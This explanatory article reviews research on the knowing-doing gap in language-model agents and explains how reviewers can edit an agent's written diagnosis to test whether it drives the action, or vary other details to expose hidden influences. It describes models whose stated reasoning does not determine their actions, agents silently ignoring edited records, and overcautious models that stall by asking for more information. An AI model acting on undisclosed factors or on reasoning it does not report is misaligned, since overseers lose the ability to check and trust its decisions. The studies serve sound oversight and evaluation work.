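The 24 incidents with a right diagnosis and a wrong remedy are possible cases of the *knowing-doing gap*, the tendency of a model to state a correct belief and then act against it. Wrong remedies were less common after a right diagnosis (15% of incidents) than after a wrong one (40%). The 24 incidents still make up 60% of the 40 wrong remedies because most diagnoses were right. Some studies of the gap lead with the share of failures that follow a correct belief, and others with the failure rate after a correct belief. These two figures aren't comparable.

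The count can't show whether the diagnosis constrained the remedy, which is what experiments with edited diagnoses are for.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

Two studies of game-playing models had already described the gap in 2024 when Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it. They used a *multi-armed bandit*, a game in which each of several buttons pays a random reward around its own hidden average. The player has 50 presses and wants the largest total, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score:

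score = average reward so far + c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, n is how many of them went to this button, and c sets how much the player explores. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player presses any untried button first, and otherwise presses the button with the highest score.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Over 64 games, 87% of its written rationales identified the right button. But after a correct rationale, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

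This case is unusually clear because the calculation determines which button to press, and no preference or contraindication could justify pressing another. The errors also clearly favored options the model already knew. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB itself.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that led to good results. They describe this as narrowing the gap. Their main evidence is that the trained models explored more and lost less reward. This is encouraging, but it isn't a repeat of the count they made for the 27B model.

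### Reacting too little and too much

Outside such games, a correct diagnosis rarely leaves only one correct action, so researchers need another way to judge the action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds one into a simulated job. A model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks, during which six kinds of problems can arise: a shift in demand, a supplier failure, a jump in freight prices, port congestion, defective batches, and a canal closure. The model sees only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port, and must include with every order a written statement of what it believes is happening. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

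Deb and Krishnan compare the model's total cost with that of two automatic policies run on the same events. The simpler policy tops stock up to a fixed level every week, regardless of symptoms. The better one keeps a running probability for each hidden problem, samples about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short list.

The better policy sees only what the model sees. A reference with access to the hidden facts would do better partly because it knew more, and nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the model's decisions. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the policy has the true probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the model gets only a description in words. The skill score is:

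skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of model) / (cost of simple policy − cost of better policy)

A skill score of 0 means that the model did no better than a rule that ignores symptoms, and 1 means that it matched the better policy. In one scenario, the rule cost $9,101, the better policy $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, Claude saved $562 and the better policy saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

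Four models each ran 50 scenarios, and a separate model read their weekly statements to see which problems they had named.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Ran out of stock in problem weeks it diagnosed | Ran out in problem weeks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
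| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four identified most problems, usually in the week the problems began. The two with the lowest skill were slightly faster than the others, but they spent more on average than a rule that doesn't use symptoms.

The share of correctly diagnosed weeks that ended with empty shelves reached 34% to 43% in scenarios with long-lasting problems. Used as a measure of the knowing-doing gap, this rate gives Grok 4.5 the smallest gap and Claude Sonnet 5 the largest, almost the reverse of their ranking by skill. Every model also ran out of stock more often in the weeks it diagnosed correctly than in those it missed. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, because a bad week is both easier to notice and harder to get through. An empty shelf can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, so they don't use this rate to rank models.

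The rate also misses models that overreact. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. It was well protected against running out of stock, but its skill score was −1.45.

Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite in a scenario where the port was congested for eight weeks. It diagnosed the congestion and stopped ordering by sea. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still declined to order because 104 units were in transit, even though those units were stuck in the same congestion. The better policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

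Claude could overreact too. In each of the nine scenarios where it did worse than the simple policy, it spent more on air freight than the whole difference between the two, and about nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little: in 87% of the scenarios with a price spike, it identified the spikes but never locked in its freight rate. For the two weakest models, the evidence of overreaction comes from reading individual runs, since Deb and Krishnan didn't break down those models' costs.

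Some of the apparent errors in action may be errors in diagnosis, because the grading model gave credit for naming a problem regardless of what the statement said about its severity or duration. A two-week canal closure and a much longer one call for different orders, so "the canal is closed" isn't a sufficient diagnosis. The detection rate also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that blamed all six factors every week would have scored 100%. The skill scores come from one run per scenario, but the differences between models are large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

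### How many errors follow a correct reading

Li and colleagues made a much larger count in October 2026, mostly with fast models that choose an action from a list and write nothing. Such a model leaves no diagnosis to grade. The researchers therefore asked it factual questions about the same situation in separate requests, such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was carrying, or whether the rules allowed some step. They did this for 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service, web browsing and coding. They tested seventeen fast systems and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1. Four of the eighteen show the range:

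| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | Some fact wrong, action right | Some fact wrong, action wrong | Errors made with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% | 81% |
| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 49% |

For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly act wrongly after reading the situation correctly. This describes the errors accurately, but the same arithmetic applies as for the shop's 200 incidents. GPT-6.1 had all its facts right in 94% of situations, so 94% of its errors would have occurred in those situations if misreading made no difference. Reading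 correctly still helps a good deal, since GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in 10.5% of the situations it read correctly and in 29.9% of those it misread.

The same six systems still chose a right action in 62% to 70% of the situations where they had got a fact wrong, perhaps because some of those facts didn't affect the choice. JEV picked the correct next step in all 300 coding situations but scored 85% on the factual questions, so a reviewer who saw only its actions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

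Many of the actions counted as errors were good ones. In three of the simulations, the researchers could calculate the consequences of each "wrong" choice exactly. When GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but was marked wrong, its action was just as good as the listed one in 34%, 64% and 96% of cases, depending on the simulation. The 85% in the table therefore overstates how often GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly and then acted badly. As models improve, a larger part of their measured error will come from answer keys that leave out acceptable actions.

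A real problem remains after these corrections. In 141 situations, all fourteen reasonably capable fast systems got every fact right and still chose the wrong action. No such shared failures would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 got 40% of these situations right.

An error of this kind may occur either because the questions left out a fact that mattered or because the model had all the facts and failed to combine them. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues built 1,200 cases in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determine the correct action. JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It always chose the correct action when given only a list of the facts, but did so only 79.1% of the time when it had to work from the full history. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied. In another 103, it acted on a true fact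 that had nothing to do with the rules.

JEV's own answers were enough to correct most of these errors. When the researchers added those answers to the request, JEV's accuracy rose to 96.8%. When ordinary code applied the rules to the answers instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%, and the same method brought three other systems to between 96.5% and 100%. Using code works here because the rules are explicit enough to program.

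Results were less clear-cut in real situations, where adding a system's own answers usually gained two to five points. For four of the stronger fast systems, this corrected 25% to 34% of the errors made with all facts right, but it also turned 2% to 4% of the correct choices into errors, and correct choices were about five times as common as those original errors. In the household tasks, more facts raised JEV's accuracy by about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16. JEV mostly lacked a plan, which a more detailed diagnosis wouldn't have supplied.

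Li and colleagues warn that correct answers to such questions don't prove that a model understood the situation or used those facts when it chose. The model answered each question separately and never stated a diagnosis before acting. Their count therefore measures what a model can report when asked, which may differ from what an agent would write in a diagnosis record.

### When the explanation names the danger

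One medical test did require the explanation to come first. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested a consumer health service that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 patient cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a statement meant to sway the judgement of urgency, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each of the 960 responses had to contain a short explanation and then one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

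The service understated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also overstated the urgency in 65% of its responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the lead researchers' institution, the service often recognised dangerous findings in its explanation but still reassured the patient.

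The clearest examples involve diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The study's supplement quotes all five responses that failed to treat it as an emergency, and four of them name the condition. One calls the test results "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but chooses the 24-to-48-hour option.

But 28 of the 33 missed emergencies were asthma attacks, and the explanations quoted for those typically give reasons why the patient isn't in immediate danger, for example because she can still speak in full sentences. The advice follows reasonably from that judgement. These responses count as a right diagnosis with a wrong action if the diagnosis is only the name of the illness. If it also includes the severity of the attack, the diagnosis was wrong by the study's standard and the action was consistent with it. Graders have to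 choose between these definitions before counting the four outcomes, and here the choice affects most of the headline figure.

The 52% also comes from only 64 responses about two conditions. In the study's peer review file, a reviewer made this objection and added that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing details such as race barely affects the output. During the review, the team tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the service missed none in 128 responses. The same reviewer complained that patients don't ask for a letter from A to D. In reply to a similar concern about realism, the team argued that it needed standard wording to isolate the effects of details like race, and that incomplete questions from real patients were unlikely to get better answers. OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that the study didn't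 reflect how people typically use the service.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues then ran the same 60 cases on six leading models. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. On the emergency cases, the models underrated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the new wording but asked for a single letter.

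Much of this is due to the scoring. Every free-text "miss" was in the 24-to-48-hour category, but many of those answers told the patient to be seen that same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check, which can't be expressed as a single letter. The physician who audited the scoring also disagreed that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it scored. Still, a reviewer who grades remedies needs a category for "test this first, then decide", or she will count some careful answers as failures to act.

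Other medical studies also find that models are better at diagnosing conditions than at managing them. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British study in which three chatbots, given ten full medical scenarios, diagnosed 95% of the conditions but managed only 56% correctly. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 39% of the answers had the right diagnosis but the wrong management, since 44% had the wrong management and only 5% had the wrong diagnosis.

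In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower failure in cancer care, in which a model's reasoning mentions the correct next step but its final decision is different. Across nine models and 2,005 treatment decisions, they found it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. This was a small part of the models' failures, since even the best model got fewer than four in ten guideline questions fully right.

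The gap was largest in the most cautious models, which tended to list two or three acceptable treatments and then ask for more information. A program detected these cases by matching text, but a model that lists three options may mention the right one without preferring it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, mainly because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one. It acted too early or without necessary information in 20.9% of guideline cases, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven cautious models. As with empty shelves in STOCKTAKE, an overseer who rewarded a small gap would have picked one of the least safe models.

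### Whether reasoning narrows the gap

Writing out their reasoning helps models act better. In the bandit games with ten buttons, the two larger Gemma2 models tried about 65% of the buttons when they reasoned in writing and 25% when they didn't. But Gemma2 was also reasoning in writing when it got 87% of its rationales right, so written reasoning doesn't remove the gap between correct diagnoses and correct actions.

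In *From Knowing to Acting*, a different group, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), compared models with and without reasoning on 1,076 tasks. They first asked each model which outside tools, such as a search engine or a database, a task required. Separately, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it used. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model correctly identified the required tools but then used the wrong ones, for three models available both with and without reasoning.

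| Tasks | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed throughout | Qwen3-235B | 43.9% | 4.3% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| Tools needed for some parts | Qwen3-235B | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8% | 13.4% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| No tools needed | Qwen3-235B | 1.8% | 19.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.1% | 42.0% |
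| | Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1% | 27.4% |

Reasoning narrowed the gap between judgement and action where the right action was to use a tool. On tasks that only partly needed tools, Claude's gap grew because its judgement improved. The share of tasks where it got both wrong fell from 92% to 50%, and some of those tasks became cases of right judgement and wrong action, so a reviewer who tracked only the gap would have mistaken the improvement for a decline.

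On tasks that needed no tool, Claude and Qwen3-235B recognised more often with reasoning that they could manage alone, yet they also used unnecessary tools more often. These errors wasted time and money but were mostly harmless, since Claude with reasoning still completed 96% of those tasks correctly. In a shop, restarting a healthy service would be the same kind of error with worse consequences.

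Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a hint in the same direction. When they told models to reason like a frontline clinician, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without extended thinking and 81.7% with it, because it sent more patients to a higher level of care than they needed. This result comes from a single run, and they offer it only as a hypothesis.

GPT-6.1's results are the most favourable evidence for reasoning. It got all the facts right but still acted wrongly in 9.9% of situations, compared with 15.3% for the best fast system. On the 1,200 constructed cases, it made 86 errors, and in 60 of them it had misread at least one of the four facts that mattered. A reviewer could find errors like those 60 by checking the diagnosis against the log. The same check would have missed nearly all of JEV's 251 errors, because JEV had the facts right.

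## Editing the diagnosis to see whether the action changes

In 136 of the shop's 200 incidents, the agent's diagnosis and remedy were both right. This doesn't show that the diagnoses led to the remedies. Logs of memory climbing after a release could lead a model to write "faulty release" and, independently, to roll back. A *bypass* is an influence of the case on the action that doesn't pass through the diagnosis.

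A model can settle on an action before it has finished writing its reasons, so writing the diagnosis first doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis determines the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured when gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, settled on its moves in a text maze where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to name a move. In the median decision, the model reached its final choice about halfway through its reasoning and didn't change it again. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also stated a choice in words, and in all but one of these the forced choice had settled first. The rest of the reasoning may only have explained a decision the model had already made. To find out whether a diagnosis affects the action, someone has to edit the diagnosis and see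 whether the action changes.

### Running the test

An *intervention* is a deliberate edit to the diagnosis or the case, made to see whether the action changes. To test the diagnosis, the reviewer works with a copy of the agent that can't touch the real shop:

1. She records the case, the agent's diagnosis and the action it chose.
2. She writes a replacement diagnosis that calls for a different action.
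3. She takes the agent back to the moment before it chose, with the same logs, rules and permissions, and puts the replacement where its own diagnosis stood.
4. She lets it choose again, and checks whether it takes the action that the replacement calls for.

The payment record from 14:15 is easy to edit in this way. The agent put the probability of a leak in the new release at 0.3, above the threshold of 0.17, so it rolled the release back. It also added two servers. The reviewer changes 0.3 to 0.05, raises the probability of more customers to 0.9, adjusts the counts of past incidents to match, and leaves everything else alone. An agent that uses its record should now add the servers and keep the release. If it still rolls back, the record didn't determine that part of its decision. If she had changed 0.3 to 0.2, a rollback would still have been right, so she would have learned nothing from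 an unchanged action.

She also needs to know how often the action changes for no good reason. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) show how to measure this in *Position, Not Provenance*. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small models that answer questions about medical scans. They changed one clinical detail in each model's own reasoning, such as the size of a mass or the diagnosis, and checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited text implied. They also reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning. Rewording changed at most 3.3% of the answers, while changing a clinical detail changed between 36% and 76%, so chance and phrasing explain very little of the effect.

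Both models gave the answer implied by the edited text more often when the text was presented as their own reasoning. When Bhowal and colleagues put the edited text in their request and labelled it "Evidence", LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 33.3% of the time. When they put the same text where the model's own reasoning would be and let it continue from there, the figure was 73.5%. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Pasting a new diagnosis into a message to the agent is therefore a different test from editing the record that the agent continues from, and a reviewer should report which she used.

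The models also used some details much more than others. Even with the edit in its own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed only 17.2% of changes to the side of the body, but 86.0% of changes to whether a finding was present. For MedGemma, the figures were 47.4% and 74.3%. An average over all edits would hide these differences, so it makes sense to test each field of a diagnosis record separately.

### Twelve models and four fixed rules

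In most real incidents, people can disagree about which action an edited diagnosis calls for. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. They ran the test on twelve open-weight models.

| Task | What the model writes first | Rule that gives the answer | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
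| Grading chemistry answers | A checklist of the points a student made | Count the ticks | Change a tick |
| Checking factual claims | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the claim | Combine them into "supported" or "refuted" | Reverse an answer |
| Checking statements against a table | A query on the table | Run the query | Change a column or an operator |
| Predicting what code returns | The value of each variable, line by line | Finish the calculation | Change a value |

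Each of these structures is supposed to determine the answer as a sufficient diagnosis determines the remedy, though none is a diagnosis of a fault. In one grading case, the model ticked seven of eight points in a student's answer about silicon atoms and gave a grade of 7. The researchers removed one tick, left the student's answer as it was, and asked for the grade again, and the model gave 6.

Each model gets two scores. Let d be the structure the model wrote and a its answer. Let d\* be the edited structure and a\* the answer after the edit. C(d) is the answer the rule assigns to d.

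- Consistency before the edit is the share of cases in which a = C(d).
- Consistency before and after is the share in which a = C(d) and also a\* = C(d\*).

The gap between them is the share of cases in which the model agreed with its own structure but didn't follow the edit. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) sets a similar standard for reasoning models. The reasoning and the answer must agree both before and after an edit, and the edit must change the position taken in the reasoning, the answer or both.

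Suppose the shop runs the test on 100 decisions. The agent's action matches its original diagnosis in 90 of them and changes to match the edited diagnosis in 60. Both happen in 55.

| | Follows the edit | Doesn't follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the original diagnosis | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Action didn't match it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The gap is 90 − 55, or 35 points. In those 35 decisions, a reviewer who only compared diagnosis with action would have been reassured for no good reason. Subtracting 60 from 90 would understate the gap, because five of the 60 decisions that followed the edit hadn't matched their original diagnosis.

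On grading, fact-checking and code, Somov and colleagues found average gaps of 18 to 23 points. In fact-checking, average consistency was 0.72 before the edit and 0.49 before and after. These averages match the eleven smaller models, and adding the largest makes the fall 0.70 to 0.46. The results for the two largest models show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Llama-3.1 70B, before | Llama-3.1 70B, before and after | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, before and after |
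|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Fact-checking | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Table statements | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Qwen3-235B's fall from 0.74 to 0.16 on code is the largest in the study's main results. A worked example helps explain it. A function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. If the researchers change the intermediate value from 4 to 7, a model that relies on its trace should answer 14. But the model can still see the function, and if it is good at programming, it can ignore the trace and get 8 directly. In fact-checking, too, models can often reach a verdict without the checklist: they got 82% of claims right on average when they didn't write one. In grading, where the answer is harder to guess without counting ticks, the largest models followed edits fairly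 well.

Some of the gap may come from mistakes in applying the rule, since a model can rely on the edited checklist and still miscount. Most of the gap disappeared when the models passed the structure to a program that did the last step. Somov and colleagues nevertheless attribute the strongest models' results on code to bypass, because those models could do the calculation.

A small gap can result from low scores on both measures. Llama-3.2 3B, for example, had a gap of zero on the table task because it scored 0.00 on both. The shop should therefore look at all the counts before it treats a small gap as a good sign.

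### When a reviewer corrects the diagnosis

Somov and colleagues introduced an error into the model's structure when it was right and replaced it with the correct version when it was wrong. Most models followed the errors more readily than the corrections, especially in grading and the table task. The gap was smallest in fact-checking.

This is a bad result for reviewers, who mostly edit a diagnosis because they think it is wrong. It's also surprising, since the case supports a correction and contradicts an introduced error. Somov and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but their design suggests one. They made corrections only in cases where the model had gone wrong, and those were probably harder for it. Whatever led it to tick the wrong boxes, such as a misreading of the student's answer, was still there when it graded again. The introduced errors came in cases the model had understood,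 where it may have found the rule easier to apply. Corrections could also be larger than introduced errors. In the study's worked grading example, the correction changed two checklist items and the introduced error changed one.

Corrections sometimes work. In that example, the model changed its grade from 6 to the correct 2 when given the corrected checklist. The medical edits by Bhowal and colleagues offer another comparison, although each was meant to contradict the model's reasoning and only sometimes happened to repair a wrong answer. When the edit was labelled as evidence, MedGemma got 172 of 374 previously right answers wrong (46%) and corrected 46 of 147 wrong ones (31%). For LLaVA-Med, the two rates were nearly equal, at 32% and 31%.

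A correction may also fail because it leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. They wrote pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in the first and unlocked in the second, let the models reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. When they edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the move changed in one pair.

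The rest of the reasoning contained conclusions and a plan, and the model seems to have acted on those. Suppose the shop's agent has written "faulty release, so I should roll back and then watch memory use". If a reviewer only changes "faulty release" to "overload", the instruction to roll back is still there. She should also delete everything after the diagnosis and have the agent reason again from the corrected version.

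Even then, she has to check the new remedy. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the models an accurate table of which files were locked, just before the models chose a command without doing any reasoning. Without the table, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With it, 32% did, compared with 6% when the model reasoned for itself. Even with the table, the model often moved files listed as locked.

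In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced all of a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but kept the camera images the same. The model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This result doesn't show which part of the reasoning mattered. If the replacement recommends an action, the model may just be following that recommendation. A test of the shop's diagnosis should therefore leave out any mention of a remedy. Otherwise, a high score is only weak evidence that the agent uses the diagnosis.

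### Harder tasks depend more on written reasoning

The editing test comes from experiments on free-form reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer already matched the final one, the remaining sentences hadn't changed it. In another, they had a second model write a mistake into one sentence, removed the sentences after it, and let the original model continue from there.

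The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when mistakes were inserted into the reasoning. Without writing any reasoning, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it may have used its reasoning mainly on problems it couldn't solve without it.

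Comparing models of different sizes gave a similar result. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In separate addition tests, models of the same size relied less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

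Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked at difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
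| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Only the maths problems had received changed numbers, so the inserted errors differed across tasks. To remove that difference, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a set of hard arithmetic problems. Gemma carried those errors through 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in school maths. On two other hard tasks, involving logic and counting, changed numbers led to wrong answers only 16% to 19% of the time. An edit can test the link only if it changes something the answer depends on.

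The increase with difficulty is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. Two people checked a sample of the Gemma results by hand and often disagreed with the automatic scoring of the hard reasoning tasks. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they found that errors carried through in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic scoring. They found the same in 15% of the general knowledge cases and none of the school maths cases.

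For the payment agent, this suggests that the diagnosis matters least in routine incidents, where the model can recognise a familiar remedy directly from the logs. A shop that ran the editing test only on easy staged incidents would probably find that changing the diagnosis had little effect on the action, and might wrongly assume the same of difficult ones. In difficult incidents, the agent is more likely to depend on its diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis does more harm.

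### When ignoring an edit is sensible

An agent that ignores a false diagnosis may be doing what the shop would want. If someone writes "overload" into the record while the traffic graph is flat and memory use is climbing, a good agent should notice the conflict and still roll back the release. Somov and colleagues would score that as a failure to follow the edit. In Jia and Mu's experiment, similar behaviour produces the right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the only one of their three models trained specifically to reason, carried through the fewest errors overall, and they suggest that its training taught it to check its own steps.

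The claim that models were resisting edits that the case contradicted is an unconvincing defence of those tested in *Breaking the Chain*. If it were true, they should have followed corrections more readily than errors, but most did the opposite. The argument isn't conclusive, because a model that had misread the case could have mistaken the correction for an error. Somov and colleagues also told the models that the structure took priority over the rest of the case, which helped some and made others worse.

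The maze experiment gives the objection more support. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. It is reasonable for a model to resist a suggestion more strongly when it is confident, if the confidence is justified, but the medical models that Feng and colleagues measured were often confident and wrong.

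The reviewer can avoid much of this difficulty by picking an incident in which the evidence leaves two causes open and switching the diagnosis from one to the other. The mixed afternoon at the payment page is a good candidate, because either customers or a leak could explain the time-outs. The agent has less reason to ignore such an edit than one that the graph plainly contradicts. She should also make some edits that correct real mistakes, since the agent has no good reason to reject those.

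She can then separate the agents that object from those that say nothing. An agent might write "the record lists overload, but traffic is flat, so I am treating this as a faulty release". It hasn't followed the edit, but it has openly revised its diagnosis, and the new diagnosis explains its action. If it rolls back the release without comment, the record still lists overload, and nobody can check the diagnosis behind the action. Jia and Mu's results suggest that silence is common. Their automatic judge counted 27% of Gemma's continuations as explicit self-corrections, but the human annotators often found that the model had just ignored the error.

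### What the experiments leave out

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, could edit the reasoning of the company's unreleased model. Most of the 2026 experiments used open models, largely because researchers must be able to replace a model's words and make it continue from them, which most companies that sell access to closed models don't allow. Apart from Qwen3-235B, those open models were small or moderate in size. The strongest current models might do better or worse, and size alone is a poor guide because bigger models followed edits more reliably when grading but less reliably when tracing code.

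Somov and colleagues also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode to compare them fairly with other model families. An agent that reasons at length after writing its diagnosis has more opportunity to apply the diagnosis or reject it. The filing and maze experiments did use reasoning, and the reasoning as a whole clearly influenced the action. But they involved three small models and very simple worlds, and in the filing experiment the bare facts had little effect on their own.

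The fixed rules are the hardest feature to reproduce in real work. A checklist with six ticks means a grade of 6, but "faulty release" may permit a rollback, a repair or switching off one feature. An agent whose diagnosis changes may therefore sometimes have a good reason to keep the same remedy. The shop would have to list the acceptable actions for each diagnosis beforehand, use only pairs of diagnoses whose lists don't overlap, and check whether the agent moves from one list to the other. It would mostly test clear-cut incidents and learn less about those with several reasonable remedies. An agent might also follow every edit and still respond to something missing from its diagnosis, and changing the diagnosis wouldn't reveal this.

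## Finding influences on the action that the diagnosis omits

Suppose the shop's agent passes the editing test, but it rolls back immediately if a premium member reported the time-outs and runs the 20-minute test first if an ordinary customer did. None of its diagnoses mention membership.

To find a bypass like this, the reviewer holds the diagnosis fixed, changes one other detail of the case, and checks whether the action changes. The *direct effect* of a detail is how much more often the action changes when that detail changes than when nothing does, with the same diagnosis in place throughout. Let a(x, d) be the agent's action in case x with diagnosis d. Let x′ be the same case with one detail changed, and let a₂(x, d) be the action when the reviewer simply runs the original case again. If P is the share of cases, then:

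direct effect = P(a(x′, d) ≠ a(x, d)) − P(a₂(x, d) ≠ a(x, d))

The second term is there because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent may act differently on two identical cases.

The reviewer has to insert the diagnosis herself, because if the agent wrote its own, the customer's membership might change the diagnosis and, through it, the action. That would also be a fault, since membership has no bearing on whether a release leaks memory, but she could find it by comparing the two diagnoses.

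### Two hundred pairs of cases

The reviewer prepares 200 pairs of payment-page cases and inserts the same diagnosis into all of them. The two cases in a pair differ only in whether a premium member or an ordinary customer reported the problem. The agent acts differently in 30 pairs, or 15%. When she reruns 200 unchanged cases, the action differs in 10, or 5%. That leaves about 10 percentage points to explain, though with samples of this size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16.

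The direction of the changes is also informative, because random variation should favour premium members about as often as ordinary customers. If the agent rolled back sooner for the premium member in 25 of the 30 pairs and for the ordinary customer in 5, the difference of 20 pairs would match the 10 points. This comparison would miss an influence that helped premium members as often as it hurt them, so both figures are worth reporting.

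She must also be sure that she has changed only one thing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to medical exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers changed. But their program also wrote "45-year-old" whenever a question didn't open with the patient's age, even if the patient was a newborn. Some of the answers may have changed for that reason, and the paper describes the result as a stress test rather than a clean measurement of cause.

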